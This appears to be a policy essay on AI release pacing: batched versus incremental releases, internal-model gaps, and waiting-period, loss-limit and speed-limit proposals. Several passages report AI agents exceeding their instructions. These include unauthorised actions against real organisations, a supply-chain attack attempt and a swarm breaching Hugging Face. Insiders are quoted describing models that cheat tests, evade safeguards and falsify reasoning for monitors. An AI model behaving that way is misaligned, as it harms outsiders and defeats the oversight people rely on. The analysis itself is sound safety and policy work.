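EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model in the comparison, failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot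 longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company. The comparison may also reflect model size as well as generation, since Sol is smaller than Astra in the GPT-6 series. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, and if GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%.

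Other tests of the same two generations show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on graded challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |
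| Complete attacks in simulated settings | 27% | 59% |

These gains are large, but far from a move from never to always. Steady improvement can look sudden on a long task. If an attack has 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that completes each step with 90% reliability finishes the attack 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time. At 95% reliability it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Real agents can often correct mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an earlier milestone that was less abrupt. Epoch AI noted that a newer and stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had first tested completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

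Small releases help with a threshold of this kind if a developer releases a model while success is still partial. In the 20-step example, a model with 90% reliability per step would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 runs, and people could take that success as a warning that stronger models might soon succeed regularly. A developer that went straight from 80% reliability to 99% would skip this warning, because at 80% the model succeeds only about once in 87 attempts.

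Someone also has to run the right test in time. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, about three months before AISI published its Zero Energy result. OpenAI's own assessment had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the AISI result still changed official advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to reassess their resilience straight away, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

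### What defenders gain from a delay

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to a Mythos-class model nine weeks before the public got one, and they evidently used the time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

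The benefit has limits. A published patch protects only the people who install it, and the ten thousand flaws found by May were more than maintainers could quickly repair. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, a short head start may help defenders less than its length suggests. Glasswing also covered only about 200 organisations, so small companies and public bodies depended mostly on others to repair the software they used.

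Rivals limit how long a delay is useful. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download the same ability without comparable safeguards. A company that holds back a dangerous model for a year may therefore gain only four to seven months of real protection. The protection could last longer for Mythos Preview, since AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly.

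The NCSC observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). By the NCSC's account, attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access to run existing hacking tools against familiar weaknesses, and those tools gave them no new abilities. This points to a cause other than open models catching up with the spring's leaders, although the timing is consistent with that explanation. Holding back the strongest models does little against such attacks, which need only a model that is good enough and cheap enough to run constantly.

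Restricting a model to a small group of expert users reduces deliberate misuse, but it can't rule out harm that the model causes by going beyond its instructions. AISI's own testing led to AI agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. At the time, only selected organisations had access to the model without its cyber safeguards.

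### Copying and racing

A model that few people can use is harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which can transfer much of its ability at far lower cost. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it worries that the copies could be released without safeguards. It therefore routes suspected distillation requests from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. Withholding a model entirely gives stronger protection, but only for as long as the delay lasts. A batched release eventually gives imitators the same abilities to copy as a series of incremental releases would, but all at once.

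Releases may also speed up competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks later. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up AI development, and released it once public models had nearly caught up. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect the pace of the field. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow that pace, as would a quieter announcement.

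These are reasons to delay a release, but it is unclear whether they are reasons to make releases larger. Fewer releases give rivals fewer occasions to respond, but a larger jump may alarm them more. The reaction doesn't depend only on the size of the jump, though. ChatGPT was a modest advance on models that developers could already use, and it started a race mainly because millions of people tried it. Publicity can also undo the benefit of secrecy, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but every rival could still learn from its announcement what was possible.

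The most extreme plan for avoiding this competition came from Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The founders intended to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it. They hoped that having no customers or product schedule would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This plan would put every capability gain into a single release.

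Sutskever has since moved towards gradual release. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw value in staying out of the daily market competition, but said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. One of his reasons was that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He also said that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and that he couldn't think of a field that had made its products safe mainly by thinking about them beforehand.

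He also said that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. A gradual release would limit how many people could use the system at first, or what it was allowed to do. But if no intermediate model had been released, the first users would still face the whole jump in ability, and nobody outside the company would have had a weaker version to learn from.

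## Held-back models at work inside the company

A company that withholds a new model from the public can still use it internally. The model may already be writing the company's code, running its experiments and producing training data for its successor. This is the largest difference between holding back AI and holding back ordinary software, because an unreleased software feature does nothing. The code behind Google's outage of June 2025, for instance, lay idle for two weeks and harmed nobody until someone activated it.

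Unlike an unreleased software bundle, an unreleased model can therefore spread its faults to later models. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models grew partly because some of their answers went into later training data, and a model that only staff have used can pass on a fault in the same way. An inherited fault is also harder to trace, because developers often look for problems by comparing a model with its predecessor, and that comparison won't reveal a fault they share.

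### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's own measurements show the gap between internal and public models most clearly. The table uses figures that 机器之心 took from the company's charts. Lower loss is better. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Public | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
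| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan confirmed that the November model is the strongest one Anthropic now uses internally. It scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. If Anthropic releases it next, users will get that gain in one step, when they could have had it in two steps of 2.4 and 4.5 points. Some gap between internal and released models is unavoidable, because a developer has to test a model before selling it, and staff use is part of the testing.

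OpenAI has a similar gap. Its loss on a private set of its own code is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. (The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't comparable.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The 0.029 gap is therefore a little over two months of progress at the recent rate, but would have been 16 months at the old one.

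### How much AI speeds up the research

Staff at both companies use AI heavily to build more AI. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that, in mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's view of a product that had just gone on sale, so it's poor evidence of how large the gain was. But it suggests a commercial reason to delay release, since competitors can't use the model until then.

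METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the best estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's index was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

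METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

There are several reasons to treat the estimate with caution. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access to unreleased models was restricted, and that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

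The 80% in METR's estimate covers all help from AI, including help from models that anyone can buy. The estimate's main limitation for the question of batching is therefore that it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic moves because of the models it holds back.

When research speeds up, the same release delay leaves the public further behind staff. Suppose users always get a model 90 days after staff do. The public would be 3.4 points behind at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 index points a year, and 6.4 points behind at 1.9 times that pace.

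The delay is also growing. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If internal progress continued at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the gap would grow by about two points a month, from 6.9 points to about 13 after three months, or nearly a year's progress at the earlier pace. Progress may be slower, because Anthropic also put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

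### Harm before release

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 ran on a model that the public didn't have. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, discussed the findings with Patel (2026) in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

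No release schedule could have prevented this incident, because the model had no public users. The agents harmed another company because they could act on systems outside OpenAI. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

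They worried most about two problems. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating, including by getting around its safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people and software monitoring them.

In the replies Mills quotes, the companies didn't dispute the main point. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

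The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article what share of staff agree. The article does show that some insiders are considering an indefinite form of batching, in which companies would never release frontier models publicly and would instead sell products built with them, for example in science or mathematics.

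### Patel's proposal for public use first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes a rule that would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to prepare a release. They could also make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to improve their own models during the 90 days.

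Patel regards recursive self-improvement as the most dangerous use of a model, because a faulty model could poison the training data of later ones or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. On this view, a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it should trust it even less with that work. Patel also expects the rule to alert governments to what AI can do, stop one company from gaining too much power, slow the race between companies and help developers find alignment problems.

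Patel expects that without such a rule, the gap between internal and public models will grow, even when measured in months. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research. The company has to build filters and user interfaces, set up secure service with cloud providers, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as making slides. Each new release may also provoke the public or the government if it threatens more jobs.

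Sales may come to matter less than reaching superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness as evidence. The letter estimated that Anthropic's own staff accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and internal use of Claude.

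These are an investor's estimates, and recent releases don't yet fit the prediction well. OpenAI released at least six models in eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so releasing them evidently wasn't too much trouble. Sales also pay for the computers that research needs. Anthropic's pause fits better, though the company said it paused for safety, not because of the effort of releasing models.

#### Whether a model unfit for the public is unfit for research

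Patel claims that any problem a company must solve before releasing a model is one it must also solve before letting the model build its successor. This is true of problems such as deceiving people or exceeding instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly those faults, and they would be at least as worrying in a model that designs training runs.

The claim is weaker for misuse. A model that does exactly what it is told would be dangerous on public sale, because some customers would ask for help with weapons, but it might be quite safe among vetted staff who never ask. Patel replies that a monitor too weak to catch a customer making a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch rogue agents in a data centre. But the two monitors work under different conditions. Inside a company, a monitor can check everything the agents do, and staff can halt a suspicious experiment without losing much work.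 A monitor for a public model has to screen requests from millions of strangers without invading their privacy or blocking too many honest requests.

The argument for keeping a held-back model away from research is strong if the company can't control the model, as Mills's sources fear, but much weaker if the company is holding it back for fear of what customers would ask for.

#### What 90 days of public use could reveal

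AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by Patel but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be much evidence that a model can safely build its successor. The doubt is well founded, because the public mostly asks a model for essays, advice and code. They don't let it control thousands of experiments or edit the training data for the next version.

Allowing a company to make the public version refuse AI research adds to the difficulty, because users then couldn't test the model on the work the rule is about. The public and internal versions may also have different safeguards. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, the version with extra safeguards, had been on sale. Evidence about Fable's behaviour would then have to substitute for evidence about Mythos.

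Public use could put an upper bound on a model's rate of sabotage, but it couldn't rule out sabotage inside the company. Suppose that one in a million conversations on the imaginary service, which has 100 million a day, gives the model a real chance to sabotage something important. That would be 9,000 chances in 90 days. If the model took none of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of sabotage would be 3/9,000, or one in 3,000. If research agents then met 30,000 such chances, a rate at that bound would produce about ten acts of sabotage.

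This is useful evidence, and probably more than a few weeks of laboratory tests would provide. But its value depends on the company recognising sabotage and on the model behaving the same way in both settings. A model that can tell a customer's project from its developer's training system could behave well for 90 days and then behave badly.

Release also creates risks that internal use doesn't. Criminals may find a way around the safeguards, and rivals may train their own models on the released model's answers. If the strongest internal models are as hard to control as Mills's sources say, selling them for 90 days to learn about them could do serious harm. Patel's rule avoids this only if companies respond by delaying both release and research, in which case the rule would slow development as well as test models.

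#### The effect on batch size

None of the published responses to Patel addresses whether the rule would lead companies to build fewer, larger models, but we can infer the likely incentives. A company would have to publicly release every model it wanted to use in research, and each release would require a fixed amount of testing and preparation. That favours fewer models with larger steps between them. But a company that waited to combine two models into one would go without the first one's help in the meantime. That loss grows as AI becomes more useful in research, so the rule would probably favour frequent releases in the long run.

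A company could still build a model far ahead of its public ones, but the rule would at least prevent the company from using that model to widen the gap.

### Waiting periods

Patel's rule amends a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues for slowing AI development but rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes that US law impose a waiting period after training, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

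Anthropic has begun a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). After those two weeks, a new model may start helping to build its successor, while the public waits until the pause in general releases ends. The trial thus slows research a little without narrowing the gap between internal and public models.

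The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such rules would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

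In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The waiting period has a larger effect on the later milestone, presumably because each generation of models has to wait and the delays add up. All the figures are medians from very wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

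#### Whether waiting rewards larger steps

A simple waiting period gives companies no reason to combine models. Suppose a company finishes a model every T days and must wait W days before using each one in research. Each model is W days old when researchers can first use it and W + T days old when the next one replaces it. The best model they may use is therefore W + T/2 days old on average.

| Waiting period | New model every 30 days | New model every 180 days |
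|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 90 days |
| 14 days | 29 days | 104 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 180 days |

The company that trains more often has tools 75 days newer in every row. The wait slows both companies by the same amount and doesn't change the advantage of small, frequent steps.

The details of a law could change this. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. If each assessment costs about the same, a company would spend less on them by taking fewer, larger steps, as with any fixed cost of testing.

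By contrast, the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" encourages small gains. If the law defined it as a gain of five index points, a company could make a series of four-point gains and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small gains add up.

The law would also have to define when a model is finished. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, so in a sense every model helps to build its next version. If the clock started only at the end of training, a company could keep one run going for a year and use saved versions of the model in research along the way. The eventual release would then be the kind of large, late step that small releases are meant to avoid. The law would close this gap if it counted each saved version as a model once staff used it.

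Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that delaying the use of finished models also creates an overhang of AI capability. If the government repealed the rule or a company broke it, every waiting model could be put to work at once. The overhang is small for a 14-day wait, but for a 90-day wait it would be about six index points at Anthropic's recent pace, and it would grow if the agency lengthened the period.

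### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that pretraining loss is the best single guide to AI progress and could become a shared standard. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

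*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Then they would agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate of progress, the loss would take two and a half to four months to fall from 0.732 to that range.

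Limits on pretraining loss could directly control step size, because companies would stop at each limit and the distance between limits would set the largest step in pretraining. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they would know early whether a model had passed a limit.

#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures but saw three problems with using loss to set a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have done little to restrain OpenAI's progress in that time.

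The second problem is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train towards a slightly different objective, and the finished model might be just as good. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Customers never see the loss, so they wouldn't mind. Making a model score worse on a general capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

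Companies also split text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 120. If one splits the page into 150 pieces and the other into 200, their losses per piece are 0.80 and 0.60. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI. Defenders of the proposal replied that it's easy to correct, for example by dividing the total error by the number of words.

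Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would build smaller base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan cited as evidence automated alignment tests on four models that went through the same training after pretraining. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

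The difference is modest, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the model most aware of being tested. Stronger base models also bring their own danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less reasoning to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, such as capability scores after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain.

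#### What happens when a limit is lifted

A loss limit is the most likely of the three kinds of rule to cause a large jump. Larsen and colleagues argue that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, and could use them all as soon as it was lifted or broken. Thieves could also pass the methods to someone who had never accepted the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that developers would spend the time finding better ways to train.

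If a limit held OpenAI's loss at 0.70 for six months while its methods kept improving at the recent rate, the first model after the limit could have a loss 0.078 lower. That drop is 2.7 times the present gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's strongest known internal model. The 0.078 figure is an upper estimate, because a company that can't train stronger models will probably improve its methods more slowly.

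A series of closely spaced limits would reduce the problem, since the company could use only part of its stock of methods at each step. It could still make large gains through reinforcement learning. o3 scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand, and that a limit does not have to end abruptly. They would prefer to also restrict research into better pretraining methods.

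### Limits on the pace of capability growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The effect of a speed limit on step size would depend on how regulators measured speed. If they allowed 12 index points a year, a company could take twelve one-point steps or a single 12-point step in December. If it could also carry over unused allowance, it could release nothing for two years and then 24 points at once. A yearly limit would therefore permit batching, and a company that wanted to save on testing might well choose it. Regulators who wanted small steps would also have to cap the largest single step. They would have to count internal models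 too, or a company could keep to the limit in public while its own staff used a much stronger model.

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the resources that go into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing, publish how much of it goes to improving capabilities and let outside auditors check the figures. In their example, a pacing rule cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of computing, and 51% goes to serving customers.

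This approach slows the production of new gains, so a rule would hold back fewer finished models. It has its own overhang, because progress would surge if a company switched the computers back to research. It might also make small releases more attractive, because a company with half its computers reserved for customers has more capacity to serve a new model and less reason to keep that model for its researchers. Dean and Larsen don't examine this effect, which could be weak if the company used the extra capacity to sell its older models more cheaply.
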